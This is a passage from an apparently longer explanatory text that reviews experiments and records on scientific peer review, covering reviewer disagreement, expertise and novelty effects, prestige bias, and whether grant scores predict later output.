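*The Relation of Scientific Creativity and Evaluation of Scientific Impact* is one of the few studies to compare creativity ratings with an outside measure. University students, mostly in their first two years, judged descriptions of studies that had achieved high or low scientific impact. They rated the high-impact studies as more rigorous and more practically useful, but less creative. Choosing the studies they rated most creative would therefore have tended to select low-impact research. However, impact is an imperfect criterion too, and experienced scientists might have rated the studies differently.

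## Experiments inside grant and paper review

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students with little at stake. Researchers have also run experiments inside working review systems, where specialists decide which papers a conference accepts or which projects get funding. Some repeat the review of the same submission, while others vary who judges a proposal or what the judges know.

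### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS is a leading conference in machine learning, where conference papers count as major publications. In 2014 its programme chairs chose about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two independent committees review each one. Reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

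The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers and found almost the same level of disagreement (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

| | 2014 | Random choice | 2021 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with split decisions | 25.9% | 37.5% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 75% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
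| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 25% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

The "random choice" columns show what would happen if both committees drew lots while accepting about the same share of papers. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so by drawing lots they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. The 2014 figures are less certain because each committee accepted fewer than 45 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a rerun would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the same papers.

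In *Publishing Without Journals*, a proposal to replace journals with open archives, Lorig (2026) calls such a process "closer to a noisy lottery than to a measurement". This is a reasonable description of the final decisions but too harsh on the scores behind them. In 2021 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586, so the committees agreed on a good deal that their accept-or-reject decisions don't show.

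In 2021 the second committee confirmed 85% of rejections and 49% of acceptances, but committees that rejected 77% of papers at random would confirm 77% of each other's rejections. As a share of the possible improvement over chance, the result was the same for both kinds of decision, so these figures do not show that reviewers are better at recognising bad papers than good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar gap for grants. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of poorer applications and 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap may also arise because few applications met the standard.

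The evidence on the top-rated papers is more worrying. NeurIPS committees recommend a few accepted papers for talks, either a full oral presentation or a shorter "spotlight", and the rest get only a poster. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and agreed on three, only 8% better than chance. Between them, they recommended six papers for oral presentations, and in every case the other committee recommended only a poster. The numbers are small, and the committees also considered which papers would interest a broad audience. Still, the choice of a single best paper would have depended heavily on which committee made it.

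Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become noisier between the two experiments, although submissions rose more than fivefold and many researchers had complained that review was getting worse as the conference grew. The conference had also recruited many more reviewers, so the result does not show what happens when each reviewer has more to read.

### What a split decision means

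If a paper has a true quality and the conference a fixed standard, one of the two committees must be wrong whenever they disagree, but the experiment can't show which. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the other committee's reviews to the senior reviewers who had handled these papers, and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they said the other committee was right.

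Borderline papers account for a good part of the disagreement. The share of split decisions drops from 23% to 16% if a paper that one committee accepted as a poster but was willing to reject counts as agreeing with the other's rejection, and a paper that one committee rejected but was willing to accept counts as agreeing with the other's decision to accept it as a poster.

Some disputes had a correct answer. For example, one committee might find an incorrect proof, or very similar earlier work, that the other had missed. The programme chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they thought each had a fatal flaw. But no proof could settle reviewers' disagreements about how valuable a contribution was or how much a limitation mattered.

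Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference to estimate where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. After they removed the effect of reviewers' generosity or harshness, about half of the remaining variance came from particular opinions. They call this half "subjective", although it includes mistakes as well as differences in taste.

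They then simulated a conference with this much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, and a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers the first had accepted. The real figure was about 50%, but the difference is within the margin of error. Ordinary differences between reviewers may therefore explain most of the inconsistency, without any prejudice against particular kinds of paper.

Committees that agreed could still be wrong, since they might share the same errors. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if some errors are unavoidable, inconsistent errors may be better than consistent ones, because the same kind of paper is not rejected every time. An author whose paper one committee misjudged can submit it to another conference, and many do so successfully.

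The agreement between committees does, however, put an upper limit on their accuracy. In the earlier model of scoring, the correlation between a panel's average score and true quality is at most the square root of the correlation between two such panels. For the 2021 scores, the maximum is √0.586, or 0.77. Errors that the committees share would bring the true figure below 0.77, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

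The 2021 experiment probably overstates the disagreement slightly, because authors received both sets of reviews and some put more effort into answering the more favourable set. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher average score.

### Reviewing the same grant application

Grant reviewers might agree even less than paper reviewers, because they judge work that nobody has done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

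*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a presentation of the project by Carnes and Pier (2017), measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers' scores was 0.08. After panels met, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so members had persuaded one another without coming closer to other panels' decisions.

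Part of the problem was how reviewers used the scale. Hamilton (2018) writes in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a university news report on the study, that each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A funder can partly correct for this by comparing each reviewer's scores with that reviewer's usual level, but that doesn't help when reviewers find different weaknesses.

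As the title of Hamilton's report suggests, the applications ranged only from good to great, and reviewers agree less when applications are similar in quality. But agreement was also low in an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had failed to win funding.

Agreement is often higher than Pier and colleagues found. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations (another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes of the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. Agreement at these levels is still low enough to change many decisions.

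Choosing different reviewers may not increase agreement much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined whether agreement was associated with reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, or features of the application. Several of these were associated with agreement, but most of the effects were small.

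### Published papers under invented names

In an experiment published in 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different leading journal. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised the articles, which left nine to go through review. The journals rejected eight of them, in many cases for "serious methodological flaws".

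Peters and Ceci did not resubmit a comparison set under the original authors' names, so nobody knows how many of the articles the journals would have rejected anyway. The experiment therefore cannot show that the authors' prestige had got the articles published, although many readers draw that conclusion.

Chance alone could have produced this result. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, so completely random decisions would have rejected about seven of the nine articles on average, and eight or more 44% of the time. If the journals had been as consistent as NeurIPS, where a second committee rejects about half of the accepted papers, the chance of eight or more rejections would have been only 2%. So either these journals were less consistent than NeurIPS or something else counted against the articles, which may or may not have been their lost prestige. Nine articles are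 too few to conclude much more.

The second set of reviewers may also have been right. In his blog post *Science fails us again*, the economist Chris Blattman wrote that he would not be surprised if the median psychology paper was methodologically flawed, partly because psychologists love to publish studies with samples of 18, "like this one". If prestige helped the articles the first time, some of the later rejections may have corrected mistaken acceptances.

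In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary published alongside the experiment, Armstrong (1982) drew a more general lesson from studies of journals. His mocking "author's formula" advises anyone who wants to be published to avoid important problems, surprising results and clear writing, and not to challenge existing beliefs. The resubmission experiment does not test this advice, because it changed the articles' supposed authors but not their findings.

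Lorig cites better evidence of prestige bias from a controlled experiment at a 2017 computer science conference. Reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured papers from famous authors and prestigious institutions more than did reviewers who judged the same papers without names.

### Experts who know the topic best

Boudreau and colleagues worked with the organisers of a grant competition at an American medical school to run their experiment with randomly assigned evaluators. The competition's first round asked individual researchers for new ideas on endocrine disease (disorders of the hormone system) and attracted 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. The 12 best would each win $2,500 and form the basis for a second round worth $1 million.

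The evaluators were 142 of the school's researchers, with an average of 101 publications. Roughly a third had published on the disease, a third had only worked with someone who had, and a third had no link to it. Each evaluator scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 evaluations, or about 14 per proposal. The process was triple-blind, meaning that evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who the other evaluators were, and applicants did not know who was judging their proposals.

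To measure what they call intellectual distance, Boudreau and colleagues had a professional librarian describe each proposal with keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. They compared these with the keywords of each evaluator's publications. The less the two sets overlapped, the greater the distance.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Those who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher, on average, than those who had. Scores were 1.10 points higher for the most distant pairs of evaluator and proposal than for the closest, or 0.86 points higher after adjusting for some evaluators being harsher in general. This difference is large compared with the scores' standard deviation, which was 1.7 after removing average differences between proposals and between evaluators. Proposals were assigned at random, so the closer evaluators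 had not simply received worse ones.

Boudreau and colleagues found that average scores rose with evaluators' distance, while the spread stayed about the same. This counts against one of the three explanations they considered, that distant evaluators merely knew less. If that were so, their scores should have varied more around the same average.

Evaluators might also have been trying to hold back rivals when they gave close proposals lower scores. If so, the researchers expected especially harsh scores for proposals that were both close and novel. They found no such pattern, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect (the estimate was −0.38, with a standard error of 1.06). Stronger evidence against this explanation is that nearly all evaluators' scores changed with distance in the same gradual way, although some evaluators should have had much more to fear from competitors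 than others.

The researchers favour an explanation based on bounded rationality, the limits on what people can notice and work out. They suggest that anyone can see a proposal's strengths, but finding subtle flaws takes expertise, so close experts find more to criticise. This fits the results, but if close experts had given higher scores, the same theory could have explained that too, on the grounds that they noticed more strengths.

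Experts' lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked each proposal using only the score from the evaluator whose expertise was closest to it, proposals moved an average of 32 places from their positions in the group's ranking. But the scores were so noisy that using almost any single evaluator would have moved proposals about as far. A simple model with the same amount of noise gives a shift of 30 to 35 places.

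The researchers therefore adjusted the experts' scores for individual harshness and for distance. This moved the experts' ranking of the best proposals further from the group's. If noise had caused the disagreement, the two rankings should have moved closer together. The researchers infer that experts see differences between strong proposals that other evaluators miss, but they had no later results to check this against.

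Evaluators whose expertise is close to a proposal's topic may behave differently in other systems. Boudreau and colleagues mention a study by Danielle Li which found that NIH applications were more likely to win funding if they cited members of the review committee. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together.

### Highly novel proposals

The same competition is one of the main sources of evidence for a novelty penalty. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles.

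Evaluators seem to have liked new ideas up to a point. Scores rose with novelty at first and then fell, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty for novelty. In the main analysis, a straight-line fit put the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel one.

This finding is less secure than the one about distance, because an experimenter can assign evaluators at random but cannot make a proposal more novel without changing anything else about it. The researchers instead adjusted for topic, the author's publications and citations, and features such as the number of references and figures. They had this information only for some applicants from the medical school's own university, which reduced the data from 2,130 pairs to 689. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, those pairs cover only about 49 proposals, which is few for so many adjustments.

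Readers have to trust the adjustments to believe there is a penalty at all. Without them, the estimate shrinks from 2.67 points to 0.25, with a standard error of 0.20, so the penalty could easily be zero. Boudreau and colleagues find it reassuring that adding more controls generally made the penalty larger, since this suggests that hidden weaknesses in the novel proposals did not cause it.

The size of the novelty penalty is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about seven places out of 150. By a rough calculation, the later estimate implies a drop of about 20 places. The earlier version also found that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty.

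Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledge that novel proposals may truly have a lower expected value. They cite Lee Fleming, who found in his research on patents that new combinations of technologies were less successful on average but more variable, and produced more breakthroughs. A funder who wants a breakthrough might therefore choose some proposals that deserve a below-average score. Evaluators cannot use a single score from 1 to 10 to show that a proposal will probably fail but could be extremely valuable.

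Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that funders who rank proposals by average score will tend to reject novel ideas, because these are less likely to get consistently high ratings. If so, a funder could support more novel work by paying attention to proposals that divide reviewers. This might not have worked at the medical school, where evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about conventional ones.

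### When reviewers see other scores

Many review systems let reviewers see each other's scores before the final decision. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) tested how this affects judgements in two grant competitions at a research university, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. After scoring a proposal, evaluators saw other scores and could change their own. The researchers varied whether the other scores were higher or lower than the evaluator's own.

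Lower scores influenced evaluators more than higher ones did. Seeing lower scores also led evaluators to look for weaknesses, whereas those who saw similar or higher scores wrote shorter comments, often about their confidence. Lane and colleagues suggest that reviewers worry more about false positives than about false negatives.

Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 4 and 8. After seeing each other's scores, the first raises theirs by half a point and the second lowers theirs by a point, so the average falls from 6 to 5.75. A duller proposal that both reviewers scored at 6 keeps its average and now ranks higher. A controversial proposal can therefore miss out on a grant because reviewers shared their scores, even though nobody has learned anything new about the proposal.

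The reviewers may have had a sensible reason for this. A single flaw can make a project fail, so a colleague's low score could mean they had missed one, while a high score is less likely to mean they had missed a strength that would make up for a proposal's weaknesses. But a reviewer who sees only a number cannot tell whether the colleague found a flaw or is just harsh.

### Noise, bias and the number of reviewers

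The experiments at NeurIPS and with NIH applications mainly show noise, which adding reviewers would reduce. They could not have detected a bias that reviewers share. Peters and Ceci's result could come from noise, prestige bias or both.

Boudreau and colleagues provide good evidence that being close to a proposal's topic makes reviewers score it lower. Across a whole competition, this could act much like random error in the scores. If one proposal happens to get three specialists and another gets three outsiders, the first could lose up to a point regardless of its merits. Funders can reduce this effect by giving every proposal a similar mix of reviewers or by adjusting scores for how close each reviewer is to the topic.

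A bias against novel proposals would be harder to correct than disagreement between reviewers, since every additional reviewer might share it, but the evidence for it is much weaker. There is better evidence that evaluators give more weight to low scores, because Lane and colleagues controlled which scores they saw. This is also easier to prevent, since a funder can collect scores independently and average them before any reviewer sees the others' scores.

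## What records of accepted and rejected work show

Experiments on peer review seldom last long enough to show what happened to the rejected work. Journals and funders keep records of their decisions, so researchers can trace the submissions years later and check whether the accepted ones turned out better. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they are harder to interpret.

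### Missing papers and the effects of acceptance

Much rejected work cannot be compared with accepted work because it is never published or carried out. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* followed 331 articles that the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* had rejected. Other journals eventually published 243 of them (73%), and the rest could not collect citations. The share that cannot be compared is probably larger for grants, since researchers drop between a third and a half of rejected proposals.

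A study that leaves out papers that were never published can find a bias that doesn't exist. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel papers and 100 conventional ones, and accepts 20 of each. Of the 80 it rejects in each group, 30 novel papers and 50 conventional ones are later published elsewhere. A researcher who can find only published papers will count 20 acceptances among 50 novel papers (40%) and 20 among 70 conventional ones (29%). The journal will seem to favour novelty, although it accepted 20% of each group.

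Authors may revise a rejected paper before publishing it elsewhere. If they used the reviewers' criticisms to repair a weak analysis, the original version may have deserved its rejection, even if the published one later became famous.

Acceptance brings readers and money, so accepted work would probably do better than rejected work even if editors and panels chose at random. Sending a paper to reviewers may also help its author a little. In *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied about 551,000 invitations to review for a medical journal. People who clicked to decline had probably seen the title and abstract, while those who ignored the email probably had not. The two groups had cited the manuscripts' authors equally often before the invitation, but afterwards those who clicked cited them 12% to 14% more.

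This effect is real but small. The journal sent about 15 invitations per submission, and about 45% of the people invited clicked to decline. Each person who declined made about 0.002 extra citations a year, so a typical author gained roughly 0.01 citations a year. A second method, which compared weekday invitations with weekend ones, gave estimates more than ten times as large, but these still imply a gain of at most about 0.2 citations a year.

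### Manuscripts that journals turned away

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. Editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. But at least one of the journals had rejected each of the 14 most cited papers, as Siler says in a news report quoted in Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014).

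Leading medical journals reject nearly everything, so the 14 rejections don't show that the journals did worse than chance. If a group of journals picked 5% of its submissions by lot, it would have a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) of rejecting all of 14 particular papers. The rejections are still good evidence that the journals could not reliably spot future classics. If they recognised such papers well enough to accept half of them, they would almost never reject 14 in a row. If they accepted a fifth, this would happen about 4% of the time.

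Bornmann and Daniel (2010) argue in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* that the later success of a journal's papers is not enough to assess its decisions. The assessment also depends on what share of submissions deserved publication and what share the journal had room for.

Most other journals' records also show that rejected papers do worse on average. Articles accepted by the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* averaged 8.1 citations over three years, compared with 5.2 for all submissions, including those nobody published. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports a wider gap at a journal of social simulation, whose own articles averaged 34.4 citations, while manuscripts it rejected and other journals published averaged 13.7. The standard deviation for these rejected manuscripts was 28.5, about twice their average,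 so a few must have done very well.

These gaps could reflect the benefits of acceptance as well as the quality of the papers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* partly avoids this problem by comparing each rejected manuscript with other papers in the journal that eventually published it. Those papers all had the benefit of the same journal's name, but the rejected manuscripts received only about 40% as many citations as the journal's median paper.

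Another solution is to look only at rejected papers, since none of them benefited from acceptance. Economists often post drafts online before publication, which makes rejected papers easier to follow. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes how David Card and Stefano DellaVigna used these drafts to trace submissions to leading economics journals. Among the rejected papers, those with better reviews later collected more citations. The reviewers had therefore noticed something that other economists also valued, although both groups may share the same prejudices.

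EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a digest for science editors, draws a further lesson from Siler and colleagues: procedures that raise the average quality of published work may also increase the risk of rejecting outstanding or unconventional work. This would happen if editors screened out every paper with a visible weakness, because some excellent papers have one. The medical journals' record fits that explanation, but it also fits random error.

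### Whether grant scores predict results

The NIH gives each fully reviewed grant application a percentile score that ranks it against others, with 0 as the best. Two teams used almost the same records to study whether these scores predict what a grant will produce, and came to opposite conclusions.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) analysed 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. All of the researchers had received money, so the benefit of being funded could not explain differences between them. After adjusting for the field, the year, and the applicant's publications, career and institution, grants with scores about ten points worse produced 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. Reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. The scores also predicted exceptional work, as grants with scores ten points worse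 produced an estimated 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores accounted for about 1% of the variance in citations. When one grant was drawn at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

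One reason for the disagreement is restricted range. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but it is a weaker guide to who is best within a professional team, because everyone on the team is already tall. Similarly, a score that separates good applications from bad ones can look almost useless once the bad ones are gone. The table illustrates this effect, assuming that scores and later output are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications.

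| Applications included | Correlation between score and output | Variance in output that scores explain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 25% |
| Best-scoring 40% | 0.31 | 9% |
| Best-scoring 20% | 0.26 | 7% |
| Best-scoring 10% | 0.23 | 5% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. In the last row, the panel had already rejected most of the weak applications, but a researcher who saw only that row might think the panel was a poor judge.

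However, restricted range explains less of this dispute than one might expect. Fang and colleagues found that each additional point on the score went with 9.6 fewer citations, so ten points went with 96 fewer, a large difference for grants with a median of 128 citations. But citations vary so widely between grants that the difference accounts for hardly any of the variance. In Li and Agha's wider set of grants, scores would also account for about 1% of the variance, by a rough calculation from their averages.

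The teams were mostly describing the same relationship with different statistics. A 15% difference in average citations is useful to a funder that awards thousands of grants, but the scores are close to useless to a panel choosing between two strong proposals. Fang and colleagues also warn that the relationship may be partly due to timing. Standards for funding rose while papers began to receive more citations, so newer grants would tend to have both better scores and more citations.

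Neither analysis included the applications that the NIH turned down. Leaving them out restricts the range of scores, and any false negatives would be among them. If the assumptions behind the table held, Fang and colleagues' result would imply a correlation of about 0.19 across all applications, which would explain 3% or 4% of the variance. This suggests that the scores have real but modest value, but it can't show how many excellent projects the NIH missed.

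### Borderline papers and famous institutions

If reviewers or editors hold some authors to a higher standard, the papers they reject from those authors should turn out better than the ones they reject from everyone else. Researchers can rarely check this, because most journals keep rejected papers secret. But ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

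In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) used this record to examine 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 that scored close to the acceptance threshold. Senior reviewers, called area chairs, decide these cases. Papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution were slightly less likely to be accepted than papers with the same scores and such an author. The gap was 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. Under a stricter test, gaps of this size could easily have arisen by chance, but the 2.8-point gap among 2026 submissions was statistically significant under the same test.

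ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but authors may post their papers online under their own names before the decision. The gap was 3.4 points for papers posted this way and 0.2 for the others. Area chairs may therefore have used the authors' institutions as a clue to quality, although authors who post early may also differ in other ways.

Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for rejected papers that should have been accepted. They traced about 70% of the borderline rejections and compared how much each paper had been revised before it was published elsewhere. Rejected papers from less prestigious institutions collected fewer citations than other rejected papers with the same scores, and adjusting for revision barely changed the estimated difference.

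This evidence against a higher standard is not strong. Authors at famous institutions may attract citations more easily whatever the quality of their work, which would hide some of the good papers the conference rejected. Under the most extreme assumptions about the untraced papers, the rejected papers from less prestigious institutions could have been substantially better or substantially worse than the rest. The study also begins after reviewers have given their scores, so it can't detect bias in the scores.

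### Two records of novelty

In the grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, highly novel proposals seemed to lose points, although the evidence depended on statistical adjustments. Publication records cover many more decisions, but the evidence from them is mixed on whether novelty is a handicap.

Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) counted a published paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common. Novel papers took longer to gain recognition and appeared in journals with lower impact factors (roughly, the average number of citations a journal's papers receive). Both editors and readers seem to have penalised novelty, but Wang, Veugelers and Stephan knew only where papers were published, so they could not tell whether leading journals had rejected the novel ones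 or never received them.

In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues analysed records of submissions to 49 journals, two in biology (*Cell* and *Cell Reports*) and 47 in the physical sciences. After adjusting for features such as the number of authors and references, they found that the most novel fifth of papers were accepted 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%.

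The preference for novel papers came mainly from editors, since reviewers' recommendations had little to do with novelty overall. At *Cell*, among papers that reviewers liked equally, the acceptance rate was 18.1 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel. Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel papers than about others.

Being conventional helped even more. Besides measuring the most unusual pairs of journals in each paper's references, Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how common its typical pair was. The most conventional fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth. A paper can score highly on both measures. A study of how cells divide, for example, might cite mostly cell biology journals but also use a method from a statistical physics journal. In general, the papers with the best chances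 combined something unusual with a familiar background, although *Cell* accepted fewer highly conventional papers.

Much of the rejected work is missing from these records. Teplitskiy and colleagues could find only about half of *Cell*'s rejected papers, and their physics data shrank from 44,350 submissions to 6,785. If novel papers are less likely to appear anywhere after a rejection, the journals will seem to favour novelty more than they do, as in the example of the 200 papers. The researchers think the missing papers are unlikely to have seriously distorted their results, because they found a similar preference for novelty in a smaller set of *Cell* submissions whose original text they had.

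#### Different measures of novelty

The findings may conflict partly because the researchers defined novelty differently. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for pairs that are cited together less often than chance would predict, which can include pairs that hundreds of earlier papers have cited. Boudreau and colleagues also counted new pairs, but of keywords instead of journals.

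The definition of novelty is a plausible explanation for the conflict between these results, since reviewers may like rare combinations but distrust unprecedented ones. Establishing this would require applying both measures to the same set of submissions, including the rejected ones.

Neither way of counting journals necessarily captures what reviewers mean by novelty, because a paper can report a surprising result with an ordinary list of references. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) analysed the reviews of 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and sorted reviewers' comments on novelty by what they said was new. Half of the comments that could be classified concerned results, 28% concerned methods and 22% theory. Authors emphasised results even more, promoting new findings in the introductions of 87% of papers.

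Yang and Zhang used nearly the same measure of novelty as Teplitskiy and colleagues, and found a correlation of only 0.05 between it and the share of the introduction spent promoting the paper's contributions. Either researchers who write unusual papers promote them hardly more than others do, or the measure misses much of what researchers consider new.

Promotional language was associated with more favourable comments only among the most novel third of papers. For papers of middling novelty, it was associated with more disagreement between reviewers. Yang and Zhang suggest that wording matters most when the evidence leaves room for interpretation. They also conclude that promotion backfires for less novel papers, but their estimates for that group are close to zero. The analysis covers only accepted papers, and its statistical models explained about 1% of the variation in reviewers' novelty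 ratings, so it provides little evidence about why novel papers get rejected.

#### Before and after the results

Timing may also contribute to the conflict. Grant reviewers judge research before anyone has done it, while journal reviewers see the results. Gross and Bergstrom argue in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) that this difference affects what researchers choose to work on. Teplitskiy and colleagues use Gross and Bergstrom's model to explain how the same unbiased scientists could turn down novel proposals but welcome novel papers.

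In a simplified version of the argument, reviewers value a finding by how much it changes their minds, and a project that fails is worth nothing. They give one hypothesis a 50% chance of being true and another a 10% chance. Confirming the first would raise their confidence by 50 percentage points, and confirming the second would raise it by 90, so a journal would prefer a paper that confirms the second. But a grant panel has to allow for failure. It expects 25 points from the first project (0.5 × 50) and only nine from the second (0.1 × 90), so it funds the first.

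On this account, novel proposals do badly because applicants may have good reasons to believe an unlikely hypothesis but no results yet to persuade the panel. The panel may still reject an excellent idea. Campaigning against prejudice would not prevent this, but inexpensive pilot results might.

The explanation cannot account for why the novel papers studied by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan appeared in lower-ranked journals, since those papers had results. Teplitskiy and colleagues add that *Cell* may be a rare journal whose editors have enough time and expertise to judge complicated new work.

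### Crowded inboxes and crowded fields

Few selectors have that much time. According to the University of Vermont's *new study reveals editorial trends top science journals*, editors at *Science* reject about 80% of submissions before any outside reviewer reads them. Of the 1,008 manuscripts in Siler and colleagues' study of three medical journals, 772 received this kind of rejection from at least one journal. The earlier calculation with 1,000 reviews showed why a panel can choose worse as the pile grows. Records of crowded systems suggest that a growing pile also changes which ideas people notice.

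Henning Piezunka and Linus Dahlander (2015), in *Distant Search, Narrow Attention*, studied organisations that invited suggestions from outsiders. When suggestions piled up, the organisations paid more attention to familiar ones and less to those furthest from what they already knew, although they had presumably hoped to hear ideas they would not have thought of themselves.

Overload may explain why organisations that receive many suggestions favour familiar ones, since managers can assess those faster. But these organisations may also have more established products, which leave less room for unusual changes, or their popularity may attract more outsiders who know little about what is practical. Piezunka and Dahlander observed which suggestions organisations took up, but did not independently test whether the neglected ones would have worked. Their study is therefore good evidence that attention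 narrows, but weaker evidence that the organisations lost good ideas.

A whole scientific field can become crowded too. Someone who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000. In a field that publishes 100,000, the same effort covers one paper in 500, and the reader must rely on other people to say what matters. This makes it harder for a new idea to find the few people who would understand it, even if every one of them would judge it fairly. (AI-written submissions now add to the pressure.)

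In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) compared citations across fields of different sizes and over time. When a field published more papers each year, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already famous. New papers were less likely to become highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changed more slowly. Chu and Evans argue that overloaded scientists rely on work that everyone recognises, so new ideas don't get the attention they need to compete.

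Other explanations could produce the same pattern. A large field is often an old one, and may already have made its most important discoveries. Growth might come mostly from minor papers that were never likely to become classics. Scientists may also cite a famous paper out of habit while getting their ideas from newer work, which would make the science look more stagnant than it is. Comparing fields of similar age helps account for the first possibility, but researchers cannot tell from citations alone whether a neglected paper deserved more attention. They also cannot randomly assign fields to be large or small, so the effect of crowding on scientific progress remains uncertain.

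### After a leading scientist dies

Researchers cannot randomly remove a field's dominant figure, but premature deaths come close to doing so. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) compared areas of the life sciences that had lost an eminent researcher with similar areas whose leading researcher was still alive. The title alludes to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

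After such a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited. Outsiders with valuable ideas seem to have been staying away.

Azoulay and colleagues found that few of the eminent scientists held editorial or funding positions that would have let them directly block outsiders' papers or grant applications. Their evidence points more to outsiders' reluctance to challenge a leader, especially where the leader's collaborators formed a close group or agreed on the same approach. Outsiders may have expected a hostile reception, or thought that the area already had someone better placed to solve its problems.

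The deaths may also have freed grants and journal space that the collaborators no longer used. The finding is an average across many areas, so some eminent scientists may have been right to discourage particular ideas. Still, if outsiders stay away because they expect to fail, records of accepted and rejected submissions will undercount the good ideas a field loses, because they leave out ideas that were never submitted.

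## Historical cases of resisted discoveries

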